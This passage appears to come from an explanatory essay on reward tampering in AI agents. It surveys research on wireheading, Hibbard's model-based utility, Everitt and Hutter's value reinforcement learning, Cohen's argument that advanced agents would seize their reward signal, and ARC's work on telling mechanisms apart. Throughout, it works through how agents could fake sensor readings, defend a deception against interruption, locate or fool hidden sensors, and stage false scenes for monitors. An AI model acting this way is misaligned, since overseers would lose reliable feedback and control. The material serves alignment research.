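The calculation assumes that interruption leaves the robot with 0 and that this is worse than carrying on. Whether it is worse depends on the agent's rewards, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define death as receiving no more percepts, and prove that an AIXI-like agent treats it as a state with a reward of 0 forever. If the agent knows its environment and its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever it can. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore make this agent seek death instead of avoiding it, although the same change doesn't affect behaviour in ordinary reinforcement learning.

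If rewards ranged from −1 to 0, a deluded robot could fake at most 0 per step, the same reward it would get if it were dead. It would then have no reason to guard the photograph. But it might destroy itself before it could delude itself, because honest work would earn it negative rewards. Martin and colleagues suggest that this incentive could stop an agent from becoming dangerously intelligent, but they warn that a suicidal agent is a safety risk too.

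*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down. An AI with this goal and access to its own off-button would press it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how a related design could fail. If people want an agent to shut down, but it mistakenly gets reward for each useful step towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

A deluded agent may also become less cautious the longer it survives. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving real risks, its estimate of the risk on its present course falls towards zero. Only its own death could prove the danger to AIXI, and it cannot learn from that. If AIXI starts out equally unsure whether its risk is 0.001 per step or nothing, it gives the dangerous possibility a probability of about 27% after surviving 1,000 steps, and less than 1% after 5,000. It may still believe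 that actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A robot that had seen people switch off similar robots might not become so complacent, so the theorem gives little reason to rely on that complacency.

An agent willing to fake its reward still has no reason to fake its safety by making itself believe that nobody will ever interrupt it, because it has to use its current beliefs to decide whether to do this. The robot currently believes that h is 0.001 and that changing this belief would not keep the technician away. By its present estimate, the false belief would leave its expected total at 1,000, while a real defence could raise it to 10,000.

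### False inputs from other people

Other people can also deceive the agent if they can change what reaches its sensors. An owner might show the robot a recorded scene to test it, and a burglar might hold a photograph in front of its camera to hide a theft. Such deception works on real machines, whatever their goals. Radio signals that imitate those of satellites can give a GPS receiver a false position, light aimed at a laser scanner can make it detect obstacles that are not there, and stickers on a road sign can make image-recognition software misread it.

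A self-deluded agent's values still affect what it does next. If a burglar shows a photograph of a clean floor to a robot that maximises a reward for seeing one, the robot has no reason to remove the photograph and may try to stop its owner from removing it. The burglar could also bribe the robot, giving it a reason to unlock a door by showing it a clean floor only after it does.

Removing the incentive for self-deception does not solve this problem. Everitt and Hutter designed an agent that uses its reward to learn what people want and has no incentive to wirehead. They concede that somebody else might still wirehead it, or that it might wirehead itself by accident. In one of their examples, the agent has no preference between leaving its reward signal alone and fixing it at 0.

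The argument that the agent will learn the right goal also assumes that its reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The justification given is that self-deception usually takes deliberate effort. That is a fair point about accidents, but an attacker can deliberately make the reward inaccurate.

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess-playing agent thinks people are twice as likely to want it to avoid losing as to want it to lose. After a single reward of 1 for a lost game, it becomes certain that people want it to lose. Everitt and Hutter use this to show why an agent without their safeguard would fake the reward itself, but a fake reward from an outsider would lead the agent to the same conclusion. The agent would then try to lose real games, even though it never intended to deceive itself.

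The deception can also come from inside a system. Yampolskiy describes a rule in Eurisko that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It got a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for everything good that happened. This didn't help Eurisko as a whole, and it made the system's record of which rules were useful less accurate.

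### Lucky faults

Accidents can also raise a reading. Sunlight may wash out the stains in the camera's picture, or a poster may fall in front of the lens. With the poster in the way, the robot gets 1 for doing nothing, whereas it got 0.5 for cleaning in the earlier example. It now has the same reason to keep the poster there as if it had put it there itself. If the robot is still learning, it may also learn to repeat whatever it was doing when the poster fell.

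If a robot maintains its own camera and is scored on how clean the floor looks, it has a reason to repair only some of the camera's faults. Suppose the camera develops ten faults of equal size, five that make the floor look cleaner than it is and five that make it look dirtier. At first they roughly cancel out. The robot then repairs the five that lower its score and leaves the other five. On average, the camera now shows the floor as cleaner than it is, although the robot never damaged the camera and every repair fixed a real fault.

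## Valuing the world as the agent models it

A robot that repairs only the faults that lower its score is working toward a picture of a clean floor, while its owner wants the floor itself to be clean. *Environmental goals*, an article from Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, illustrates the same difference with an agent that people want to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed of the room, and a reward whenever somebody sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. Whether the agent is trying to get the apricot onto the plate or the button pressed matters only when it can do one without the other.

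In 2012, Hibbard proposed that an agent should compute its utility from its model of the world instead of from its sensor readings. The readings would then serve only as evidence about the world, so falsifying them would not help the agent.

### From history to model to utility

Hibbard's agent works in two steps. First, it looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

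λ(h) = the q with the highest P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that the program would have produced the agent's observations in response to its actions, and |q| is the program's length in bits. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits longer than another is chosen over it only if it makes the observations more than 1,024 times as likely.

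The chosen program has internal states z, which for the cleaning robot would include where the dirt is. The robot cannot see these states directly. In the second step, it therefore averages over them, giving each one the probability that it has in the light of the whole history:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), over all z

If a clean floor has a utility of 1 and a dirty floor 0, this sum is the probability that the floor is clean, given everything the robot has done and seen.

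The designers have to write the utility function before the robot has learned any model, so they cannot refer to a particular variable in that model. Hibbard proposes giving the robot a specification instead, such as a written description of the office floor with some pictures. The robot learns how its world works during a training period, then matches the specification to some part of its model and switches to the utility function that uses that part. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps looking. Hibbard accepts that this won't work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what kinds of things exist.

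### What a photograph does to a belief

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the floor is clean. Its camera shows a clean floor 95% of the time when the floor is clean and 5% of the time when it is dirty. (These numbers are invented.) If a clean picture arrives in the ordinary way, Bayes' rule raises the robot's estimate to

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%.

If the same picture arrives after the robot has taped a photograph over the lens, the robot's estimate that the floor is clean stays at 10%, because the camera would have shown a clean floor whether or not the floor was clean. If sweeping would raise the estimate to 80%, the robot expects a utility of 0.8 from sweeping and 0.1 from the photograph, so it sweeps.

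This only works if the robot treats its actions, as well as its observations, as evidence. Hibbard points out that the utility functions in Ring and Orseau's arguments used only observations, so his result does not contradict theirs. The robot must also know about the photograph. If a burglar put it there without the robot knowing, the robot's estimate would rise to 68%.

Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his own motives. He could not see his dogs but believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they really were. Watching a film would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the dogs. Everitt and Hutter draw a comparison with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which gives pleasant delusions to anyone who enters it. In their comparison, a reinforcement learning agent would enter the machine, but an agent that values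 states of the world would not.

### Two small worlds with a delusion box

Hibbard tested the proposal on paper with two artificial worlds. The simpler one contains a hidden switch that keeps its value for four steps and then resets at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. It can watch the switch or overwrite its observation with any value.

An agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its observations, it guesses on every step and averages 0.5. It therefore does not use the delusion box. However, it needs only one real observation after each reset, so the calculation does not rule out using the box on the other three steps.

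In the other world, three hidden variables normally cycle through seven states, and at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and gets utility for matching the third, which it can work out from its last observation. If it stopped observing, errors would build up, and by Hibbard's equations its guesses would be right about 96% of the time after seven steps, 72% after 70 and 51% after 350. Hibbard's Proposition 3 is that this agent will not use the box.

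Both worlds contain some randomness, so the agent keeps watching them. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. It would also gain nothing, because false observations would not change its beliefs about the world.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a whole class of agents is safe from self-delusion. Everitt and Hutter give a short general argument. They divide the state of the world into the state of the agent's sensors and everything else. If the utility function depends only on everything else, tampering with the sensors changes the agent's expected utility only if it also changes something outside them.

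They also show that a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still reward self-deception. The signal that reaches the agent is part of the world, so a utility function can assign a utility of 1 to any world in which the signal is 1. To avoid this, a utility function based on a model must also refer to the right part of the model.

The model has to be accurate as well. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. If it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This is a reasonable answer for gross errors, which would soon show up in the agent's work, but it doesn't cover a model that is right about almost everything except the difference between a clean floor and a convincing picture of one.

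### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues recommend a version of Hibbard's idea as a remedy for input tampering. An agent that plans ahead usually keeps a belief state, a summary of what it has seen and done that it uses to predict what it will see next. In the belief-based design, the reward function takes the belief state instead of the latest observation.

A robot with this design might try to change its beliefs directly, for example by replacing its world model with one that treats every picture as the real scene and then looking at its photograph. Everitt and colleagues prevent this the same way they prevent tampering with the reward function. The robot scores its future with its current model, according to which the floor behind the photograph is still dirty. If the robot also plans as if its current model will guide all its later actions, it has no reason either to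 change the model or to protect it from change.

Four conditions must hold, including that the reward function stays fixed and that the world model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the robot's actions.

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would give the second one high scores for a dirty floor. In a neural network, the belief state may be thousands of numbers with no labels. If the reward function misreads some belief states, the robot can earn reward by getting into them.

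Finally, the belief state must contain information about the task, and whether it does depends on what the model is trained to predict. Training a model to predict observations rewards it for keeping track of dirt only if some possible future observation would reveal the dirt. In the grid with the fake diamonds, this condition holds because the agent can clear the fakes from its view and see the real diamond again. In the office, somebody might lift the rug and expose the dirt. If nobody ever did, the dirt would not affect any future picture, and the model could lose track of it without making a wrong prediction.

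A reward function could instead use the full history of actions and observations. The impractical version described two sections ago gives reward only while the agent follows a strategy that its designers already know. A more useful version would detect from the history that the floor was clean, and leave the agent to find an efficient way to clean it. A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. The advantage of beliefs is that the agent has already interpreted the history. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of which kind is easier to design or train to future experiments.

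A history-based reward does not stop the robot from replacing its reward function. Once the robot has installed a new one, the old function no longer determines its reward and so cannot discourage the change. Designers would have to combine a history-based reward with a defence against this kind of tampering, such as having the robot judge the future by its current reward function.

### Reward as evidence about what people want

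Everitt and Hutter see two difficulties with writing a utility function over an agent's model. Vague goals such as making people happy are hard to define, and people can't write a function over an internal state they can't interpret. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems, because people only have to give reward when they are satisfied. Everitt and Hutter designed value reinforcement learning to keep this advantage. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and tries to maximise that function instead of the reward.

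The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, contains its predictions. B(s | a) is the probability that action a will lead to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s. The second, C, concerns what people want. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. These probabilities imply C(r | s), the probability that the reward people would give in state s, before any tampering, is r.

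When the agent receives a reward, it rules out every utility function that would have given the state a different score. The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), over all s, r and u.

By itself, this does not improve on reinforcement learning. Every utility function that remains after the update gives the state a score of r, so the average score is also r. The agent therefore values an action by the reward it expects to receive, so it still has a reason to fake that reward.

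### The agent that would rather lose at chess

Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows how this happens. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It considers two utility functions. Both score the neutral position as 0, but u₁ scores a loss as −1 and u₂ scores it as 1. The true utility function is u₁, and the agent gives it a probability of 2/3 and u₂ a probability of 1/3.

If the agent loses with its reward signal intact, it expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, so losing is worth −1/3. If it instead loses on purpose and sets the signal to 1, it becomes certain that u₂ is correct, because only u₂ gives a lost game a score of 1. The loss is then worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under either function, so the agent chooses to lose the game and fake evidence that people wanted it to lose.

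To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s), for every reward r.

The rule allows an action only if the reward the agent predicts (B) has the same probabilities as the reward it thinks people would give (C). If the agent loses and fixes the signal at 1, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B but only 1/3 under C, so the rule forbids the action.

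| Action | Value without the rule | Value with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Lose with the signal intact | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose and fix the signal at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

The agent now chooses the neutral position. The rule still lets it learn from an honest loss which function was right, but it cannot expect in advance to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Its expected confidence in u₂ is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3, the same as before the game. If it rigged the signal, its expected confidence would rise from 1/3 to 1. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside doesn't tell you whether there is any, but what you see does. Faking the reward is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

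Their theorem states that, for an agent that follows the rule, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), over all s and u.

The reward has disappeared from the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The reward drops out because the rule lets the agent replace B(r | s) with C(r | s), and the agent's revised beliefs about u, averaged over the rewards and weighted by those probabilities, equal its original beliefs.

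### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work, but most of the behaviour described in the earlier sections, such as protecting a photograph for years, takes many steps.

They also assume that the agent always has at least one permitted action, and that B and C agree in every state where the sensors are intact. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because designers have to supply a suitable C. One method is to find a few states in which the agent is certainly not deceiving itself, then solve for the values of C(u) that reproduce the agent's predicted rewards there. The number of such states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards, so ten functions and seven rewards require at least two states. For goals such as human happiness, nobody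 knows how to list the candidate utility functions.

A practical advantage of the rule is that the designers only have to compare two sets of probabilities, without listing the actions that count as wireheading or inspecting the agent's state for tampering. But some kinds of tampering leave the probabilities unchanged. If the agent thought u₁ and u₂ equally likely, it could lose and swap the rewards 1 and −1, and each would still have a probability of one half. The rule would allow this, and the agent would learn the opposite of what people wanted. The agent would have no incentive to make the swap, but it could do so by accident.

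Everitt and Hutter say that their own example also permits the swap, as well as fixing the reward at 0. By their definition, this seems true only in the neutral position. After a loss with priors of 2/3 and 1/3, the swap exchanges the two probabilities, and a reward of 0 should never occur. If this is a mistake, it doesn't affect the values in the table.

They also ran a small experiment with 20 states. Each state combined one of five world conditions with one of four reward signal conditions, in which the signal was intact, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the experiment used ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which the signal was stuck at 3. The other agent worked out C(u) accurately from two states with intact signals and chose only permitted actions. Under most settings, every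 permitted action led to a state with an intact signal.

The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. Both agents could move to any state they chose, and they knew exactly what each state would do to the signal. A real agent would have to learn this, and its two sets of beliefs would agree only approximately. Everitt and Hutter list the effect of such approximations as an open question.

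Everitt and Hutter's candidate functions also have to exclude the one that values the reward signal itself, since fixing the signal at 1 would then be a success by definition. No reward can be evidence against this function, because it fits any reward the agent receives, tampered with or not. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior probability may be too small to matter.

### When the signal might be the goal

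Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent would take that function seriously. People might give an agent a large reward to show that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied with the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, since the agent learns about its goal only from observations.

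In the box-and-camera example from The Decoder, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box by showing the camera a different number. No similar test could rule out the camera's reading, because every reward the agent receives will match it.

A simple calculation shows why an agent might run the test even if it doubted that the camera was what mattered. Suppose the box usually shows 0.5, the highest possible reward is 1, and the test costs the agent at most one step's reward. If reward does follow the camera, the agent can gain an extra 0.5 at each of the N steps that remain, by showing the camera a 1. If it gives this possibility a probability p, the test is worthwhile when p × 0.5 × N is greater than 0.5, or

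p > 1/N.

An agent with 1,000 steps left should run the test if it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that reward follows the camera. With ten steps left, that chance must be above 10%.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a competition, Cohen lists the paper's six assumptions. In simpler words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can think of explanations for how its world works at least as well as a person can.
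2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally.
3. It probably doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the goal people intended and against the signal.
4. It can test the two possibilities against each other at little cost, by the standards of both.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
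6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will try to take control of its reward signal, the fifth that it can find a way, and the sixth that people will not be able to stop it. Cohen concludes that such an agent, planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die through the efforts to secure its signal described in the last section.

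### Where the assumptions might fail

Cohen thinks the third assumption would fail for an agent that had only seen chess boards. "The world is a chess board, and reward comes from winning" is a much shorter explanation than one that involves the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won, so the agent might never consider the signal. He expects this exception to be of little use for agents that work in the real world, because they would need to model that world anyway. Many would probably start from a world model that already covered computers and offices.

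The fourth assumption is doubtful for an agent that cares only about the near future, as the bound of 1/N suggests. The fifth might fail if designers sealed the agent and its human operator in a room for the whole task and ended the task if anything threatened the seal. Cohen regards both approaches as workable, but doubts that most developers would accept the loss of usefulness or the trouble. He personally estimates at most a 10% chance that every dangerous agent will break at least one of the six assumptions without its developers trying to make it do so, and he describes this figure as deliberately optimistic.

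Some critics on Twitter rejected the first assumption as it applies to reward, arguing that an advanced agent wouldn't form theories about where its reward comes from, because it wouldn't be trying to maximise reward. Cohen asked them to imagine an agent that has to play a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to try things in the early rounds, find out what produces reward, and then do more of it. The critics answered that people manage this with a prior sense of what counts as success, which they update for each game. Cohen replied that pursuing success amounts to pursuing reward when reward is the measure of success.

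The example shows that a generally capable agent must be able to pursue reward, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would do so everywhere. A person who works out how a game awards points may want them only while playing. Cohen replies that an agent that had found the strategy useful in new games would also try it elsewhere and find that it worked there too. That is plausible for an agent whose training rewards it in every setting, but it is a prediction about training and doesn't follow from the argument about boxes and cameras.

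The critics also pointed out that people do not generally try to maximise their own dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Cohen thinks this comparison fails because people are not pure reinforcement learners. Some of their desires, such as sexual attraction, appear before any experience could have rewarded them. One reader of the essay replied that Cohen had misread the critics, who do assume that genes build reward circuits into the brain. The discussion also covered whether an agent studies reward to discover its goal, or only to find better ways to reach a goal it already has. Cohen considers the difference irrelevant to the first four assumptions.

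Hibbard's agent has a specification of its goal from the start. It does not learn what to value from reward, so the question of what the reward refers to need not arise. Cohen objects that the belief-based remedy of Everitt and colleagues works only in a known environment, which would require designers to write a perfect world model by hand. Hibbard's agent does not need a handwritten model, because it learns its own and the designers only describe what matters.

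But the description can reintroduce the problem. If it includes pictures of a clean office floor, the photograph on the lens may match it as well as a clean floor does. If the robot instead learns what "clean" means from labelled examples, the label might mean either that the floor was clean or that it looked clean to the person who labelled it. Both meanings fit every example in which nobody was deceived.

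### A test that some impostors pass

Even a good description may rely on a distinction that the model doesn't contain. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, considers this possibility using a model that predicts sensor readings very well and a planner that looks for actions with good predicted readings. Some of those actions lead to good readings because the world is good, and others because somebody has corrupted the sensors. There may be no practical way to tell from the model's calculations which of these causes is behind a given prediction.

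ARC's best comparison is to the Fermat test, which checks whether a whole number n is prime. The test picks a random number a smaller than n, raises it to the power n, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. When a is 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, but 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

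Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails after a try or two. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a although they are not prime. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560 exactly.

Suppose someone defined primes only as the numbers that pass the Fermat test, and asked a computer for a prime with some additional property. If the property were rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search might well return a Carmichael number, which passes the test but isn't prime. Similarly, a robot that defined a clean floor only as whatever produces a consistent series of clean pictures might look for the easiest way to get those pictures. Either a clean floor or a convincing enough fake scene would satisfy its search.

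Better tests can identify composite numbers that pass the Fermat test. The Rabin–Miller test also checks smaller powers. It finds that 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and that 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers with a remainder of 1 or 560 could have a square with a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime. But the Fermat test doesn't show how to build the better one, and people used it for many years before they found reliable quick tests in the 1970s. A training process might likewise find a good predictor without finding a way to check it.

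If this happened in an AI system, several other remedies would also fail. Training the system to answer honestly would not help if no efficient procedure could compute the honest answer. Inspecting its internal workings would not help either, because understanding every step of the Fermat test does not reveal which of the numbers that pass are prime. Hibbard's agent would have the same problem, because its specification would match a part of the model that stood for both clean floors and false scenes.

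ARC presents this as an open possibility. It knows of no function in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient method can tell them apart. Even primes and Carmichael numbers can be told apart. Still, the post gives only about a 20% chance that some general principle guarantees such mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently and is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The principle would have to hold for every kind of computation, and nobody has yet defined "different mechanisms" precisely enough to look for a proof or a counterexample.

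The comparison may also overstate the danger. ARC suggests that the problem can arise with primes because being prime has little internal structure, whereas a model of a physical scene normally has a lot. To plan the photograph, the robot must predict where the lens is, what the tape will hold and what the camera would show without the photograph. A model that can predict all this probably represents the floor separately from the picture. The harder case is a robot that happens to find a plan that produces a false scene by testing many plans on a predictor it does not understand.

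If the two causes cannot be told apart, ARC's first fallback is to add sensors and protect them until faking all the readings is harder than doing the task.

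## How sensor design changes the incentive

Designers can try to prevent tampering by changing the sensors as well as what the agent values. They can make sensors harder to reach, add more, hide some, or collect feedback where the agent's present behaviour cannot affect it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that whether an agent tampers depends on its ability as well as its incentives. Restricting access to sensors or adding more mostly makes tampering harder, while collecting feedback that the agent's present behaviour cannot affect can remove the incentive to tamper.

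### Locks and encryption

The cleaning robot's owner could seal the camera behind glass in the ceiling, encrypt its link to the reward program, and run that program on a computer in another building. These changes would raise the effort of rewiring the camera well above the 0.05 in the earlier example. Cleaning is worth 0.5 and a rewired camera gives a score of 1, so the robot would clean instead of rewiring the camera if the effort exceeded 0.5.

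Encryption protects the picture only after the camera has taken it. If the robot can hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, the camera will take a picture of the photograph and encrypt it correctly.

The defences also have to improve as the robot does. Better tools or planning may bring the effort back below 0.5, and the robot would gain just as much from getting through. Everitt and colleagues therefore don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. They prefer designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering, because greater skill then gives it no new reason to try. But blocking access can be enough for a weak system, as it was for Eurisko.

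### One camera or two

If the reward function uses a sealed ceiling camera, the robot usually still needs its own camera to navigate. It could then fool the reward function without blinding itself, unlike the agent in the fake-diamond grid.

Suppose a robot that cannot see loses 0.6 an hour by missing its charger and getting stuck under desks. If it shares its camera with the reward function, the photograph also blocks its own view, so putting it up is worth only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the robot cleans instead. The owner then gives the reward function a separate camera in the ceiling, which raises the effort of putting up a photograph from 0.1 to 0.3. The photograph is now worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the robot uses it. The separate camera makes tampering more attractive, despite the extra effort, because the robot can still see.

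Sharing the camera is a weak protection, though, because the robot could install its own and stop relying on the shared one. If the reward function takes only one picture an hour, the robot could also put up the photograph for a few seconds and see normally for the rest of the hour.

### Adding more sensors

The owner might install several sensors and have the reward function use the lowest reading, so that the robot has to deceive all of them. If each deception takes an effort of 0.1, deceiving n sensors is worth 1 − 0.1n. But if one false scene deceives them all, the effort doesn't grow with the number of sensors.

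| Number of sensors | Cleaning | Deceiving each sensor separately | One false scene for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the robot has to deceive each sensor separately, it prefers to cheat when there are up to four sensors, is indifferent at five, and cleans when there are more. But ten sensors give no more protection than one if a single fake scene deceives them all. For example, ten cameras in a row may all point at the same large photograph. A scale under the dustbin is more useful because the photograph doesn't change its reading, although the robot could fill the bin with sand.

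Even very different sensors usually send their readings to one computer. A robot that can alter the readings there can falsify all of them at once, so adding sensors helps only if the owner also protects the computer.

Using the lowest reading also makes the reward for honest work less reliable. If each sensor has a 2% chance of failing and reading 0 in any hour, at least one of five sensors fails in about 10% of hours. The expected value of cleaning falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. If the false readings never fail, faking all five is still worth 0.5, so the owner now needs six sensors to make cleaning the better choice.

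### Sensors the agent does not know about

Discussions of hidden sensors often use the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and a pressure plate under it detects whether it is still on its stand. The operators could install a second set of sensors, keep its readings out of the AI's training, and look at both sets when they check the vault. If the AI has staged a false scene for the first set, the second set may still reveal it.

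In the office, a hidden sensor makes the photograph a gamble. Let q be the probability that there is a hidden sensor that the photograph would not deceive, and suppose the robot's score is 0 if there is one. The photograph is then worth 0.9 − q, and the robot cleans if q is greater than 0.4. But the robot might look for the sensor first. If q is 0.5 and a search always gives the right answer, the robot can use the photograph when there is no hidden sensor and clean when there is. This is worth

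0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7,

minus the effort of searching. The robot will search if that effort is below 0.2.

The AI in the vault may not need to search for the sensors, because it might infer where they are from what it knows about the operators' past behaviour. If it isn't sure whether the operators installed a microphone, it can add the right sounds to its false scene anyway. Predicting what all the sensors would show may take little more computation than predicting this for one camera.

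If the operators train a second AI to answer questions about the vault, hidden sensors may also fail to keep it honest. Like a robot that learns what "clean" means from labelled examples, the AI might learn to report what a person who saw all the readings would believe, instead of where the diamond is.

Operators control the training data, so they can probably keep a narrowly trained AI from planning for particular new sensors. The AI must finish learning before they install the sensors, and its data must contain nothing about the operators' habits. But an AI that knows a lot about human society also knows that microphones exist, and it would be hard to remove that knowledge without damaging the rest.

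The operators could instead train a model to predict the readings of any sensor they describe, then use it to predict the readings of sensors they never installed. They can train the model only on sensors that exist, so its predictions for the others may be meaningless. It may also predict, correctly, that the AI would have found and tampered with the sensor if it had been installed, in which case the predicted reading would be false too.

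An AI could also design an experiment that would expose a false scene after the event, such as by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. But the experiment could itself involve tampering and produce alarming evidence when nothing was wrong in the vault. In the most extreme case, no experiment would help because the guard has filled the vault with tiny machines that imitate whatever the operators test. These counterexamples show that the methods could fail, but they don't show that such failures are likely.

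### Asking for one sensor to disagree

Another proposal uses disagreement between sensors to find their weaknesses. Suppose the vault has ten sensors and the AI can hack all of them. The operators tell it to take the simplest series of actions that makes nine sensors agree and one disagree. If the camera is the one that disagrees, the AI has hacked either the camera or the other nine sensors. Hacking the camera is probably simpler, so the operators study how the AI did it and repair the weakness. They repeat this until the AI can no longer hack any of the sensors.

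If nine sensors show a diamond in place and a tenth shows it missing, concluding that the tenth is broken assumes that hacking nine sensors is harder than hacking one. If each hack takes 0.1 units of effort, hacking nine sensors takes 0.9, and the conclusion is sound. But if one false scene can deceive nine sensors, the AI might remove the diamond and leave only the tenth sensor accurate. The operators would then mistake the tenth sensor for a broken one and try to repair it.

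The test also has the AI attempt the wrong kind of attack. An AI that wanted to steal the diamond unnoticed would make all ten sensors agree, perhaps by altering the computer that collects their readings. An AI told to make one sensor disagree has no reason to reveal that method. Even when the AI reveals a weakness, the operators have to understand what it did. The proposal therefore seems more useful for finding faults in individual sensors than for showing that the whole set is secure.

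### What an agent can learn from corrupted rewards

So far, the agent has known what would raise its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered whether an agent could learn the right goal from a reward signal that might be wrong. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward from 0 to 1, but the agent may observe a different one. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues measured an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew everything about the world from the start.

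"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first shows that learning is impossible without some limit on the corruption. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could have.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A state with a true reward of r in one world has a true reward of 1 − r in the other, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both and therefore behaves the same way. If it earns a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in the first world, it earns 20 in the second. If the best possible total is 100 in each, its regret is 20 in one world and 80 in the other, and no agent can get both below 50. In the house, the robot has no evidence about whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

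The second result also assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. These assumptions should make the task easy, but there are still sets of worlds in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the average regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

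An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward does just as badly, given almost any starting beliefs. After visiting every state, it settles in the one that seems best. But its observations also fit a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Corrupting just two states is enough for this reversal. Everitt and Hutter's agent in the last section also treated reward as evidence, but its designers gave it a short list of possible goals and some states where it could trust the signal.

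### Feedback from somewhere else

In both results, the agent can learn about a state's reward only while it is in that state. The house robot can find out about the shower only by standing in it, where its sensor fails. Decoupled feedback lets the robot learn about a state or action without that state or action affecting the feedback. For example, it could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

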